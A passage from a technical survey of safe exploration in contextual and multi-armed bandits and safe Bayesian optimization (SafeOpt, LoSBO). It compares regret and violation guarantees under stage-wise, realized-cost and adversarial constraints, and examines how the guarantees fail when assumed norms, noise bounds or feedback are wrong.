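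Actual performance may be much better. In simulations with ten features, the algorithm stayed within the limit and had lower regret than an earlier method based on Thompson sampling (which draws its guesses at random from the plausible values). In another test, with four arms, the threshold was lowered from 0.8 to 0.2 while the safe arm's cost stayed at zero, and regret rose as the slack shrank.

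Some dependence on the slack is unavoidable. Pacchiano and colleagues prove that in a long enough run every algorithm that respects the limit must, on some problem, have regret of at least

(1 − r₀)/(21s²).

For a safe reward of 0.2, this lower bound is about 4 when the slack is 0.1 and 381 when it is 0.01. If the slack is as small as 1/√T, or 0.001 in a run of a million rounds, regret must grow in proportion to T in the worst case. For a fixed slack, however, the lower bound does not grow with T, while the regret that the safety constraint adds to the upper bound does. The two results do not settle how much of that added regret is unavoidable.

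Amani and colleagues also studied a version of the problem that is harder in one respect, because the learner observes only its loss and must infer the cost from a known formula linking the two. The √T result carries over to their problem only in special cases.

### Costs that are not linear

When the cost is a weighted sum of features, each trial gives some information about other actions. For more general cost functions, Pacchiano and colleagues use the *eluder dimension* to measure how much one action reveals about another, which the theory requires.

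The eluder dimension of a class of possible cost functions is roughly the number of times the next action can still surprise a learner who has measured all the earlier ones well. In the formal definition, an action depends on a list of earlier actions, at precision ε, if any two functions in the class whose squared differences over the list add up to at most ε² also differ by at most ε at that action. The eluder dimension is the length of the longest sequence in which no action depends on the ones before it, with the precision fixed at ε or some coarser value for the whole sequence. For linear functions, it is essentially the number of features.

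*Covering entropy* measures the size of the class instead. It is the logarithm of the number of functions needed so that every function in the class is within a distance u of one of them, for all contexts and actions. Suppose the cost is a known function, with values between 0 and 1, times a single unknown weight between 0 and 1. Fifty functions are enough for u = 0.01, so the entropy is 3.9. For u = 0.001, five hundred are enough, and the entropy rises to only 6.2.

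The two measures can differ greatly. Suppose a site has 1,000 headlines, of which at most one drives readers away. There are 1,001 possible cost functions, so the covering entropy is at most 6.9. But finding that one headline is harmless reveals almost nothing about the others, so the eluder dimension is 1,000.

For a finite class of nonlinear functions, Pacchiano and colleagues bound the regret by an expression of order

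√(T × eluder dimension × log of the class size),

with one such term for rewards and another for costs. They multiply the cost term by (1 − r₀)/s, for the same reason as in the linear case. The limit applies to the average cost of a randomized decision, and they leave open how to compute these decisions efficiently.

*Eluder-Dimension-Free Regret for Stage-Wise Constrained Contextual Bandits via Offline Regression* (Hu, Simchi-Levi and Azizan) gives an algorithm with regret of order √T and no eluder term. In each round, the algorithm refits the cost function to all past data. It then keeps every function in the class whose total squared distance from the fit, over that data, is within a known error budget, and uses these functions to determine the worst plausible cost. In step 4, it adds one bonus for actions that its past policies would rarely have chosen in the current context, and another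 for uncertainty about cost. The second bonus is multiplied by 1/s, so it too grows as the slack shrinks.

The main new assumption is that the class of cost functions is convex, meaning that if two cost functions are possible, so is every weighted average of them. The headline example violates this because averaging "only headline 1 is harmful" and "only headline 2 is harmful" gives a cost function in which both headlines are half as harmful. Hu and colleagues also require covering entropy to grow no faster than a power of the logarithm of 1/u. Their counterexample shows that low entropy is not enough for costs without convexity or some other structure.

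They also prove that their conditions on costs already imply a small eluder dimension. For costs, the result therefore mainly tightens the bound, and the improvement is only logarithmic in their own comparison. The gain for rewards can be much larger, because the class of reward functions does not have to be convex.

The method requires a lot of computation, even without an eluder term. In every round, the algorithm recomputes all its past policies to find how often they would have chosen each action in the current context. A run of 10,000 rounds therefore involves about 50 million policy calculations. If no cost function in the class fits the data within the error budget, the algorithm plays the safe action for the rest of the run. Under the assumptions, this happens with probability at most δ/4, so when it does happen, one of the assumptions is probably false.

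| Work | What the limit applies to | Main assumptions | Growth of regret with T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amani and colleagues | Mean cost of the chosen action | Linear loss; known formula linking cost to loss; convex set of actions around a zero action with zero cost | T^(2/3), or √T if the best action is a known distance inside the limit |
| Pacchiano and colleagues, linear | Mean cost of the chosen action, or the policy's average | Linear reward and cost; known safe action; for the chosen action, blends with the safe one | √T |
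| Pacchiano and colleagues, nonlinear | The policy's average cost | Finite classes of functions that contain the true ones; known safe action | √T times the root of the eluder dimension |
| Hu and colleagues | The policy's average cost | Convex class of costs with low entropy; reward class with low entropy; accurate regression; contexts drawn independently from one distribution; safe action with the same known cost in every context | √T |

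All these results also assume bounded mean rewards and costs, and noise that is either bounded or has tails with a known bound.

### Limiting the cost that actually occurs

A decision whose mean cost is exactly at the threshold will exceed it in about half of all rounds if the noise is symmetric. Dragazis and Pacchiano therefore limit the realized cost. In their model the learner observes a context X and chooses a dose a between 0 and 1. The cost is

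C = g(a) × (c(X) + ξ),

where c(X) is the mean cost at full dose and ξ is noise. The function g is known and increases from 0 to 1, so g(a) is the intensity of the action. It scales the mean cost and the noise alike, and the reward has the same form. A dose of zero costs nothing, so the learner has a safe action without having to be told of one.

Their first lemma covers every dose, and the condition given earlier for an action at full strength is a special case. The realized cost stays within τ with probability at least 1 − δ if

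g(a) × (c(X) + κ√(2 log(1/δ))) ≤ τ,

where κ limits the spread of the noise. To see why, divide by the intensity. The cost exceeds τ only if the noise exceeds τ/g(a) − c(X). For noise of this kind, the chance of exceeding a level b is at most exp(−b²/(2κ²)), which equals δ when b = κ√(2 log(1/δ)). The condition makes sure that the noise would have to exceed at least that level.

Suppose the mean cost at full dose is 0.3, κ is 0.1 and the threshold is 0.3. A limit on mean cost permits the full dose, which is an intensity of 1. A limit on realized cost with δ = 0.01 adds a margin of 0.1 × √(2 log 100) ≈ 0.30, which reduces the permitted intensity to 0.3/0.60, or about 0.5. The expected reward is proportional to the intensity, so it also falls by about half.

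This δ applies to each round separately. If every round has exactly a 1% chance of a breach and the rounds are independent, the chance of at least one breach in 100 rounds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. The lemma is stricter than necessary for any particular kind of noise. With normally distributed noise of standard deviation 0.1, the true chance of a breach at this intensity is about 0.12% per round and 11% over 100 rounds. But these lower figures are not guaranteed if only κ is known.

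Dividing δ by the number of rounds fixes this, because the chance of any breach in the whole run is then at most 1%, by the union bound.

| Rounds covered | δ for each round | Permitted intensity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.0001 | 0.41 |
| 10,000 | 0.000001 | 0.36 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00000001 | 0.33 |

Covering 100 rounds instead of one reduces the expected reward by about 17%, and covering a million reduces it by about a third. The reduction grows slowly because the margin depends on the square root of a logarithm. The margin also depends on the noise behaving as assumed at probabilities too small to check with an ordinary data set, and a wrong κ would change every figure in the last column.

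The algorithm does not know the true cost function, so it uses the worst plausible value of c(X) in the condition and picks the dose with the highest plausible reward. For linear models with d features, Dragazis and Pacchiano prove regret of order d√T, up to logarithms, with a factor that grows like 1/τ as the threshold τ shrinks. Slack plays the same role in the earlier bounds, since the zero dose has zero cost and the slack here is therefore τ. They also give a version for nonlinear functions, whose bound depends on eluder dimensions.

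The regret bound does not depend on δ, but a smaller δ still reduces reward. Regret is measured against the best policy that obeys the same realized-cost condition, so lowering δ makes both this benchmark and the learner more cautious. Regret therefore excludes the lost reward shown in the table.

Learning is also unusually easy in this model. The learner can divide an observed cost by the dose to recover c(X) + ξ, with the same noise at any dose above zero, so a tiny dose is as informative as the full dose. This holds only if all the noise shrinks in proportion to the dose. A thermometer's fixed error of half a degree, for example, would hide the effect of a very small dose. The model also suits harms that vary in size, such as heating, better than harms that either happen or do not, such as a reader unsubscribing, because it assumes that halving the dose halves the size of the harm.

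In simulations with thresholds from 0.1 to 1, the new algorithm's realized cost exceeded the threshold in 0.02% of rounds. A baseline that limits only the expected cost exceeded it in 24% of rounds at the lowest threshold and 13% at the highest. The baseline was built for a different requirement, and Dragazis and Pacchiano acknowledge that a direct comparison is not entirely appropriate. The results still show how often a rule that controls the average can exceed the limit in individual rounds.

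They also used NASA data on the ageing of lithium-ion batteries, with the current as the dose, the change in voltage as the reward and the temperature as the cost. A language model turned the records of the previous five time steps into a context of 2,048 numbers. They fitted a linear model to about half of the data and used the fitted weights as the ground truth when they ran the algorithm on the rest. The experiment shows that the method can handle contexts of this size, but it doesn't test whether real batteries follow a linear model, because the set-up assumes they do. Dragazis and Pacchiano leave a thorough test on clinical data to future work.

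## What can be guaranteed when no safe action is known or conditions change?

The stage-wise guarantees in the previous section all start from a safe action with some slack. Such an action can be hard to find. *Safe Linear Bandits over Unknown Polytopes* (Gangrade, Chen and Saligrama, 2024) gives the example of a drug whose side effects are tolerable only alongside a proportionate dose of a second drug. Withholding both drugs is safe, but it lies exactly on the safety limit, so it has no slack and a cautious learner cannot explore from it.

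No algorithm can rule out a violation without a known safe action to start from. Suppose one of two treatments is too harmful and the learner doesn't know which. Any rule for treating the first patient gives one of the treatments with a probability of at least 1/2, and that may be the harmful one. *Replicable Constrained Bandits* (Bollini, Genalti and colleagues, 2026) therefore distinguishes hard constraints, which must hold in every round and require a known safe strategy, from soft constraints, which limit only the total violation. With soft constraints, the regret bound also doesn't depend on the slack, so it no longer rises when the slack is small.

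### How to add up violations

Suppose the risk of a side effect must not exceed 0.2. The first patient receives a dose with a risk of 0.35, which is 0.15 over the limit, and the second receives a placebo with a risk of 0.05, which is 0.15 under it.

- *Net violation* adds the two differences and comes to zero.
- *Positive violation* counts only the excess and comes to 0.15.

These are the signed and positive totals from the first section. Their names vary, and Gangrade and colleagues call the total that counts only the excess the "net safety violation".

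A third measure is the number of unsafe rounds, which is one in this example. It would still be one if the first dose had a risk of 0.201, so this count can be large even when the positive violation is small.

Theorems often bound total positive violation by order √T. Ignoring constants, that is 100 over 10,000 rounds, or an average of 0.01 per round. The bound allows an excess of 0.01 in every round, but it also allows 125 rounds in which a side effect is certain, each exceeding the limit by 0.8. At most 1,000 rounds can exceed the limit by 0.1 or more.

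### Optimism about harm as well as reward

Chen and colleagues change only one step of the usual method. Under their *doubly optimistic* rule, the learner permits every arm whose *lowest* plausible cost is within the threshold, then plays the permitted arm with the highest plausible reward. The best safe arm is almost always among those permitted, so the ordinary UCB argument for low regret works again. However, the learner tries every arm, and it keeps playing an attractive unsafe arm until there is enough data to rule it out.

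How long that takes depends on how far the arm's mean cost ν is above the threshold τ. For an arm with a higher reward than the best safe arm, the main term in the bound on the expected number of plays is log T divided by

d(ν, τ) = ν log(ν/τ) + (1 − ν) log((1 − ν)/(1 − τ)).

This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much evidence each play gives on average against the hypothesis that the arm's cost is only τ. Close to the threshold, it shrinks with the square of the gap between the arm's cost and τ. For a threshold of 0.2 and a million rounds, the main term is as follows.

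| Mean cost of the unsafe arm | Plays | Total excess |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 132 | 26 |
| 0.25 | 1,870 | 94 |
| 0.21 | 44,800 | 448 |

The mildest of the three arms causes the largest total violation because it takes so long to detect. If an arm is close enough to the threshold, the learner may play it for the whole run, but then each play adds very little. Chen and colleagues also prove a bound that holds however small the gaps are. They define each round's regret as the lost reward or the excess cost, whichever is larger, and the expected total is at most √(28KT log T) plus much smaller terms. If an unsafe arm also yields less reward than the best safe one, the learner can drop it for either reason, depending on which has stronger evidence. In the long run, no algorithm that does reliably well on every problem of this kind can reduce the number of plays by more than about half.

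Logarithmic growth can still mean a lot of harm at the start. Chen and colleagues ran simulations with response and infection rates from a trial of an arthritis drug at five doses. With a 21% limit on the infection rate, the best safe dose is 75 mg, which has a response rate of 46.9%. The 300 mg dose has a response rate of 53.7%, but its infection rate is 29.3%. The main term in the bound on the number of unsafe doses given is 81 log T, which is about 560 for the first 1,000 patients. The simulated numbers were well below the bound, but the runs had 50,000 patients. With a 20% limit, the 150 mg dose would exceed the limit by only 0.9 percentage points, and they expect the learner to need about 100,000 patients before it gives that dose less than a third of the time. The guarantee seems better suited to a website with millions of visitors and small harms than to the clinical trials that motivate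 it.

In another simulation of 50,000 rounds, their method played unsafe arms about 550 times, while two methods that limit only a policy's average cost did so at least 8,000 times. Those two methods were designed for a different goal, so the comparison mainly shows how much the choice of constraint matters.

Thompson sampling performed better still for ranking the permitted arms by reward, but the learner cannot use random draws to test costs against the threshold. If the best safe arm's cost is exactly at the threshold, a random draw will exceed it about half the time, so the learner would keep excluding its best arm and regret would grow in proportion to T. Chen and colleagues therefore use a low quantile of the plausible costs.

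### What optimism costs in linear problems

Gangrade and colleagues extend the rule to actions described by d features, with linear rewards and several linear cost limits. Their algorithm, DOSS, permits an action if at least one plausible set of costs would make it safe. In any round, the reward it loses and the amount it exceeds a limit by are both at most its uncertainty about the chosen action. Over T rounds, these uncertainties add up to order d√T, ignoring logarithmic factors, which bounds both the total lost reward and the total violation.

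If the learner knew the limits, it could achieve much lower regret, of order log² T. The permitted actions then form a shape with flat sides, and the best action is at a corner. There are finitely many corners, and each inferior one is worse by a fixed amount, so the learner can eliminate them at that rate. When the limits are unknown, it also has to find the corners.

For example, suppose a dose x between 0 and 1 gives a reward of x and has a mean cost of ax, which must not exceed 0.25. The unknown a is either 0.495 or 0.505, so the largest safe dose is about 0.505 or 0.495, respectively. A learner that gives a dose of 0.5 loses about 0.005 of reward per round if a is 0.495, and exceeds the limit by 0.0025 per round if a is 0.505. With noise of standard deviation 1, the average cost after 10,000 rounds still has a standard error of 0.01, twice the difference in mean cost between the two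 cases, so the learner can't reliably tell them apart. By then it has lost about 50 in reward or accumulated a violation of 25. A lower dose would reduce the possible violation but increase the possible loss. Gangrade and colleagues move the two values of a closer together in longer runs to prove that every algorithm must, on some problem, have lost reward or violation of order √T over T rounds.

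The choice of method determines which of the two totals, regret or violation, stays small. Methods that start from a known safe action have no violation, with high probability, and regret of order √T. DOSS needs no safe action and has regret of order log² T, but its violation is of order √T. It soon identifies which limits matter, then usually chooses actions at its optimistic estimate of those limits. These actions are slightly beyond the true limits and earn at least as much reward as the best permitted action, so its errors mostly cause violations instead of lost reward. In simulations of 10,000 rounds, the average lost reward was close to zero while the violation kept growing.

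If small breaches do no harm, the trade-off largely disappears. When the total includes only rounds that exceed a limit by more than ε, the violation falls to order d² log² T/ε. In simulations with ε = 0.05, this violation had almost stopped growing after about 5,000 rounds. With finitely many actions, both totals are also of order log² T, because the learner doesn't have to locate a corner precisely.

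DOSS needs a lot of computation. Even its simplified version solves (2d)^(U+1) optimization problems per round for d features and U unknown limits, which is 160,000 for ten features and three limits. Gangrade and Saligrama's *Constrained Linear Thompson Sampling* solves randomly perturbed linear programs instead. This takes far less computation and matches the regret and risk of earlier methods.

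### When a trial either does damage or does not

*Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) ignores reward and considers only how to identify unsafe arms. Each pull returns a signal of 1 for damage and 0 otherwise. In the strictest version, an arm is unsafe if it can ever cause damage. The learner drops an arm the first time it causes damage, so it never drops a safe one. It eventually finds every unsafe arm if it keeps trying all the remaining arms.

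For an arm that causes damage with probability p, the number of pulls up to and including the first damage is 1/p on average.

| | Damage rate 10% | Damage rate 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Average pulls up to and including the first damage | 10 | 1,000 |
| Average harmless pulls before it | 9 | 999 |
| Pulls needed for a 95% chance of having seen damage | 29 | 2,995 |

Castellano and colleagues call the number of pulls of unsafe arms the *exposure*. Its expected value is at most the sum of 1/p over the unsafe arms, no matter how long the run lasts, whereas regret usually keeps growing. But exposure is a poor measure of harm. The arm with the 0.1% rate has a hundred times the exposure of the other, yet each causes damage exactly once before the learner drops it. The method doesn't help if a single incident would be a disaster, because it identifies an unsafe arm only after that arm causes an incident.

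Rare damage also takes a long time to find. Suppose 5 of 20 arms have a damage rate of 0.1% and the learner picks at random among the arms that have not yet done damage. Finding all five takes 39,250 rounds on average, including about 5,000 pulls of unsafe arms. Even then, the learner cannot detect that it has found them all, because a safe arm looks the same as an unsafe one that has not yet done damage. Setting a stopping point would require knowing the lowest damage rate an unsafe arm could have.

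If some damage is tolerable, the learner has to estimate rates. Castellano and colleagues use a sequential test that, after every pull, compares the hypothesis that the arm's damage rate is at the limit with the hypothesis that it is lower by a margin ε. The learner drops the arm once the data are 1/α times as likely under the first hypothesis as under the second. The chance of ever dropping an arm whose rate is at least ε below the limit is then at most α. With a limit of 10%, ε = 5% and α = 0.05, an arm right at the limit lasts about 145 to 180 pulls on average and causes damage in about 15 to 18 of them. With ε = 1%, it lasts more than 5,000 pulls. This bound doesn't cover arms whose rates fall between the two hypotheses, so a larger ε speeds up detection but may lose more acceptable arms.

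The same idea extends to problems with several steps, where an action may make later damage unavoidable, as when a robot enters a corridor with no safe way out. The learner marks a combination of situation and action as unsafe if it causes damage or leads to a situation where every action is already marked unsafe. Castellano and colleagues prove that the learner finds all unsafe combinations after a finite expected number of trials, and their bound grows with the longest delay before damage appears. They assume the learner can try any combination at will, which is easier in a simulator than on a live system.

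### When costs change over time

So far, each action's mean cost has been fixed. *Online Learning with Sample Path Constraints* (Mannor, Tsitsiklis and Yu, 2009) shows that if costs can change arbitrarily, a learner that must keep its average cost within a limit cannot in general earn as much reward as it could have earned within that limit had it known the changes in advance. This holds even though the limit applies only to cumulative cost, not to the cost of each action.

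A small example shows why. A bold action gives a reward of 1, while a cautious one gives no reward and always costs 0.1. The average cost over 10,000 rounds must not exceed 0.2, so the total can be at most 2,000. The bold action costs 0.4 for the first 5,000 rounds, after which two things can happen.

- The bold action becomes free. Its average cost over the whole run is then exactly 0.2, so "always bold" is permitted and earns 10,000. To come close to that, the learner must have been bold almost throughout the first half.
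- The bold action continues to cost 0.4. A learner that was bold throughout the first half has already used up the allowance of 2,000, and 5,000 cautious rounds add another 500.

To be sure of staying within the limit, the learner can take the bold action in at most two-thirds of the first 5,000 rounds, and it then loses about 1,667 if that action becomes free. All these figures grow in proportion to the length of the run. Observing the cost of both actions in every round would not help, because the two cases are identical until halfway through the run.

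One response is to compare the learner with a less demanding benchmark. *Cautious regret minimization* (Liakopoulos, Destounis and colleagues, 2019) compares it with a policy that must meet the budget over shorter windows as well as the whole run. In the example, "always bold" would not qualify because it exceeds the budget throughout the first half.

Another benchmark is a fraction of the best permitted reward. Suppose some strategy is below every limit by at least ρ in every round, and no action ever exceeds a limit by more than 1. If the learner plays the best policy with probability ρ/(1 + ρ) and the safer strategy otherwise, the average excess is at most ρ/(1 + ρ) − ρ/(1 + ρ) = 0, so the mixture meets every limit on average in each round. Algorithms can compete with ρ/(1 + ρ) of the best reward without knowing the safer strategy in advance. But with ρ = 0.1, as in the example, that fraction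 is only 1/11, so a learner could meet the guarantee by earning about 900 where the best policy earns 10,000. The algorithms that provide this guarantee when conditions change arbitrarily also typically control only net violation.

Stradi, Kalupahana and colleagues (2026), in *Truly Adapting to Adversarial Constraints in Constrained MABs*, keep the full benchmark and accept a guarantee that weakens as costs change more. They measure this change by a number C. For each constraint, they find the fixed set of mean costs closest to the actual means over the run, then add up the differences across all rounds and actions. C is the largest of these totals. If one action's cost differs by 0.4 from its usual value in 100 rounds, C is 40. If the bold action's cost drops to zero halfway through, C is 2,000 and grows in proportion to T, so the impossibility result still applies. Rewards can change arbitrarily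 without adding to C.

If the learner observes the costs of all actions after each round, both regret and positive violation are of order √T + C, up to logarithms. The learner does not know C, so its confidence sets ignore change and may wrongly exclude the best policy for a time. A mixture of that policy and a safer strategy remains permitted, with a weight on the best policy of at least

ρ/(ρ + 2C/t)

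after t rounds. With C = 40 and ρ = 0.1, the weight is 0.56 after 1,000 rounds and 0.93 after 10,000. The missing weight adds up to order C/ρ, up to a logarithm, and this is the regret that changing costs add. The safer strategy has to exist in every round, but the learner doesn't have to know it. The constants are large. With two actions and C = 0, one term of the regret bound is already about 304,000 after a million rounds, in which the learner could lose at most a million.

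If the learner observes only the cost of the action it takes, it can correct a misleading early result only by trying that action again. It may have little reason to do so when the best action keeps changing. Stradi and colleagues therefore make the learner try every action about √T times at the start. Positive violation stays at order √T + C, but the regret bound rises to √T + C√T. For C = 40 and a million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms, the regret bound rises from 1,040 to 41,000. Once C reaches √T, the bound grows at least in proportion to T. Stradi and colleagues conjecture, but have not proved, that some of this loss is unavoidable.

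## What happens to the guarantees when their assumptions are wrong?

The safety proofs so far require the user to supply an upper bound on how noisy the costs are, how large the unknown weights can be, or how fast the cost can change from one action to the next. They also assume that the true function belongs to a chosen class of functions. If a bound is too low or the class leaves out the true function, the proof no longer applies, and the algorithm may give no warning.

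Suppose an action has a mean cost of 0.22, just above a threshold of 0.2, and individual costs have a standard deviation of 0.5, but the user believes it is 0.1. After n trials, the learner adds a margin of κ√(2 log(1/δ)/n) to the average observed cost, where κ is the standard deviation the user assumes, and permits the action if the sum is at most 0.2. The results below are for δ = 0.05, 100 trials and normally distributed noise.

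| | κ = 0.5 (correct) | κ = 0.1 (understated) |
|---|---|---|
| Margin | 0.122 | 0.024 |
| Upper limit if the average cost is 0.17 | 0.292 | 0.194 |
| Decision in that case | Refuse | Permit |
| Chance of permitting the unsafe action | 0.2% | 19% |

More data does not correct the interval, because the understated margin shrinks at the same rate as the real error. After any number of trials, the upper limit is below the true mean about 31% of the time, instead of at most 5%.

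A limit on realized cost is even more sensitive, because part of its margin covers the noise itself and never shrinks. In the earlier example based on the model of Dragazis and Pacchiano, a dose of about half strength kept the chance of a breach below 1% per round. If the noise is normal with a standard deviation of 0.2 instead of the assumed 0.1, that chance rises to about 6%.

### How SafeOpt extends a safe region

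The best-studied case of this problem is the algorithm SafeOpt. *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) tests it on movie recommendation and on spinal cord stimulation for patients with spinal injuries. Engineers have since used SafeOpt and its variants to tune robots and controllers. The algorithm searches for the setting x with the highest result f(x), but every setting it tries must have a result of at least h. It starts from one or more settings known to be safe.

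SafeOpt models f with a *Gaussian process*, a probability distribution over functions. Given some noisy measurements, the model provides a predicted result μ(x) for every setting and a measure of uncertainty σ(x), which is small close to measured settings and larger further away. A function called the *kernel* specifies how closely the results at two settings are related. Each round has three steps:

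1. Compute the interval μ(x) ± βσ(x) for every setting.
2. Add a new setting to the safe set if the lower end of the interval at some safe setting, minus L times the distance between the two, is at least h. L is a *Lipschitz constant*, an upper limit on how fast f can change.
3. Consider the safe settings that might be the best, or that might bring new settings into the safe set, and try the one with the widest interval.

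For example, if h is 0.4, L is 2 and the lower end at a safe setting is 0.6, every setting within 0.1 of it is safe too. If further measurements raise the lower end to 0.7, that distance grows to 0.15. With high probability, SafeOpt never tries an unsafe setting and comes close to the best setting it can reach by such steps. It may never find a better setting on the far side of an unsafe gap.

The proof requires β to be large enough for the intervals to contain f everywhere and in every round. However many settings the learner has measured, f could still have a narrow dip between two of them. To rule this out, the proof assumes a bound B on the *norm* of f, a measure of how large and how rough the function is relative to the kernel. (The full name is the reproducing kernel Hilbert space norm, or RKHS norm.) A narrow dip generally has a larger norm than a wide one of the same depth. Without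 noise, f(x) can differ from the prediction by at most its norm times σ(x). With noise, a valid choice is

β = B + R × (a factor that grows with the amount of data and with 1/δ),

where R is the noise constant. The user therefore has to supply B, R, L and the kernel before the first trial.

### What a wrong norm does

Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) report in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* that, to their knowledge, every earlier implementation of SafeOpt and its variants replaced the valid β with a rule of thumb, often a constant such as 2, 3 or 4. They generated 100 random functions with a norm of 10, for which a valid β is at least 10. With β = 2, the intervals failed to contain the whole function in 27% of data sets on average, and the rate varied greatly between functions.

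They then ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on each of 100 such functions, with 20 trials per run. Where the algorithm used a norm bound, δ was 0.01. The last column shows their alternative, LoSBO.

| | β = 2 | B = 2.5 (too low) | B = 10 (correct) | B = 20 (too high) | LoSBO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with a safety violation, average | 3.95% | 0.86% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Runs with a safety violation, worst function | 28.62% | 13.38% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
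| Runs that never started exploring | 1.93% | 3.16% | 30.40% | 68.34% | 0.02% |
| Final performance | 88.75% | 88.76% | 82.45% | 76.69% | 90.90% |

Final performance is the distance from the threshold to the result reached, as a share of the distance from the threshold to the best possible result. In the column for B = 2.5, the violation rate averaged over a hundred functions is 0.86%, which is below δ = 0.01. But the theorem's 1% limit applies to each function, and the rate on the worst one was 13 times that limit. The per-function rate is what matters to someone tuning a single machine, who has only one function.

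Setting B very high is impractical. When B was twice the true norm, two-thirds of runs never got beyond their starting point, and even with the correct norm almost a third did not. Fiedler and colleagues also argue that users cannot tell what would count as a high value. Mathematicians can characterize the norm in many ways, but Fiedler and colleagues know of none that turns realistic engineering knowledge into a numerical upper bound. Trying several values on the real system would not solve this, because the safety limit applies from the first trial.

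The kernel can be wrong too. Fiedler and colleagues again found violations when they assumed that f varied over distances four times longer than it did. They report violations in 12.57% of all runs, but in only 943 out of 10,000 (9.43%) for the worst function. These figures cannot both be right, because the worst function's violation rate cannot be lower than the average.

### Replacing the norm with something easier to know

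LoSBO (for "Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimization") keeps the Gaussian process for choosing what to try but doesn't use it to decide what is safe. After measuring a result y at setting x, it adds every setting x′ for which

y − E − L × distance(x, x′) ≥ h,

where E is the largest possible error of a measurement. The proof takes two steps. The true result at x is at least y − E, and f can fall by at most L for each unit of distance. If L and E are valid, the guarantee is certain, not merely probable, and the user can adjust β freely without affecting safety. On the other hand, LoSBO has no proof that it explores well, and the noise must have a hard limit, which excludes normally distributed noise.

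For the LoSBO runs with zero violations in the table, Fiedler and colleagues calculated L from the true function and added 10%. SafeOpt with the correct norm also had no violations. These results therefore do not show that LoSBO tolerates wrong constants. If y − E is 0.6, h is 0.4 and the user enters L = 1 when the true value is 2, LoSBO accepts settings up to a distance of 0.2, where the result may be as low as 0.2, which is below h. The case for LoSBO is therefore that engineers are more likely to know L than the norm. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, suggest deriving L from physical knowledge or detailed simulations. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026) cautions that finding such a bound is "not trivial" in practice.

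*Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) estimates the norm from data instead. In each round, the algorithm generates random functions that fit the measurements so far and uses one of their largest norms as B. With 64 random functions, there is 99% confidence that B is high enough with a probability of at least 90%. This assumes that the true function's norm is drawn from the same distribution as the random functions' norms. But the user sets the range of the random coefficients, so B still depends partly on the user's choice. A system with an unusually sharp failure point, in particular, might not resemble the random functions. The paper demonstrates the method on simulated robots and a real inverted pendulum.

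The noise constant can also be set from samples. Most proofs assume that large errors are as rare as under a normal distribution. That assumption fails for network delays and some radar measurements, according to *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (Tokmak, Schön and Baumann, 2025). The paper's method samples the noise and uses the largest value as the bound. For a single measured quantity, 459 samples give 99% confidence that a new error will exceed the bound at most 1% of the time, whatever the shape of the distribution. The method requires a way to sample the noise and still assumes a known norm.

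An error in the model class is manageable if someone can certify its size. Suppose the true function differs from the nearest permitted one by at most ρ at every setting. *Harnessing Large Language Models to Compile Task-Relevant Context into Bayesian Optimisation* (2026) adapts the standard result to this case by widening the intervals to allow for ρ and adding terms to the regret bound, including 2ρT over T rounds. With ρ = 0.01, this term reaches 200 after 10,000 rounds. Under a safety limit, the learner could also never certify a setting that is safe by less than ρ. Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable because, as *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, no policy can be certified as safe without structural assumptions about the unknown system. That paper's own method again assumes a known bound on the norm.

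### When the feedback is false

The discussion so far has assumed that measurements are noisy but not falsified. In a penetration test, an attacker, a faulty sensor or a decoy system may report costs that never occurred. Work on corrupted bandits usually assumes that the total falsification is at most a budget C. If each report can be wrong by at most 1, C = 10 allows ten reports that are each wrong by 1, or a hundred that are each wrong by 0.1.

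With separate actions, false reports can shift the average of n trials by at most C/n. A learner that knows C can add C/n to its upper limit on cost, which makes the limit as reliable as before. Stage-wise safety still holds, because it requires only that the confidence set contain the true costs. However, the extra margin slows learning. With C = 10, an action whose cost is 0.05 below the threshold needs at least 200 trials before the margin is small enough, even without noise or false reports.

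Methods designed for low regret can often work without knowing C, though their regret rises as C grows. Some loss is unavoidable, since the learner can learn nothing from C completely falsified rounds. Under a stage-wise limit, however, a learner with no bound on falsification can be sure of safety only if it never relaxes its initial caution. For example, an action might have a mean cost of 0.1 and accurate reports, or it might have a mean cost of 0.9 and an attacker who replaces every report with one typical of a cost of 0.1. The learner sees the same kind of reports in both cases, so if it comes to use the action freely in the first, it will also do so in the second.

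Research on corruption-robust bandits has mostly concerned regret, and it is unclear whether anyone has published an algorithm that keeps a stage-wise cost limit when the reported costs are false. The guarantee of Stradi and colleagues also contains a number C, but their C measures real changes in cost, and they bound the total violation, not the violation at each decision. Wu and colleagues, in their adversarial version of Conservative UCB, let an adversary choose the rewards but assume that the learner sees them correctly. If bots click on a page that no customer wants, that assumption fails, and the recorded total can stay within the limit while real revenue falls to zero.

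False records do more damage in off-policy evaluation, because importance weights multiply them. In the headline example, the log of 100 records contained 20 showings of the lurid headline, each with a weight of 4. If 8 of those readers unsubscribed, the estimated cost of the new policy is 4 × 8/100 = 0.32, above the threshold of 0.2. Altering three of those 8 records to show no unsubscription lowers the estimate to 0.2, so changing 3% of the log is enough to make the policy look acceptable.

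An analyst who knows that at most three records are false can add 3 × 4/100 = 0.12 to the estimate. If the false records are a fixed share of the log, this allowance does not shrink as the log grows. A common alternative is to cap the weights, which limits the influence of any one record but makes harm look smaller. With a cap of 2, the estimated harm is 0.16 even on the log with no false records, so the unsafe policy passes.

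### When the feedback is late or missing

Delay alone does not break a stage-wise limit on mean cost. If the learner builds its confidence intervals only from results that have arrived, the intervals are wider but still valid, so it stays cautious for longer. But it can underestimate the cost and exceed the limit if harmful results arrive later than harmless ones, or if it treats missing results as harmless. Suppose 40% of readers eventually unsubscribe after a notification, half of them within a day. An average taken after one day would put the cost at 0.2 instead of 0.4. Counting every recent reader as a possible unsubscription avoids this underestimate, but again slows learning.

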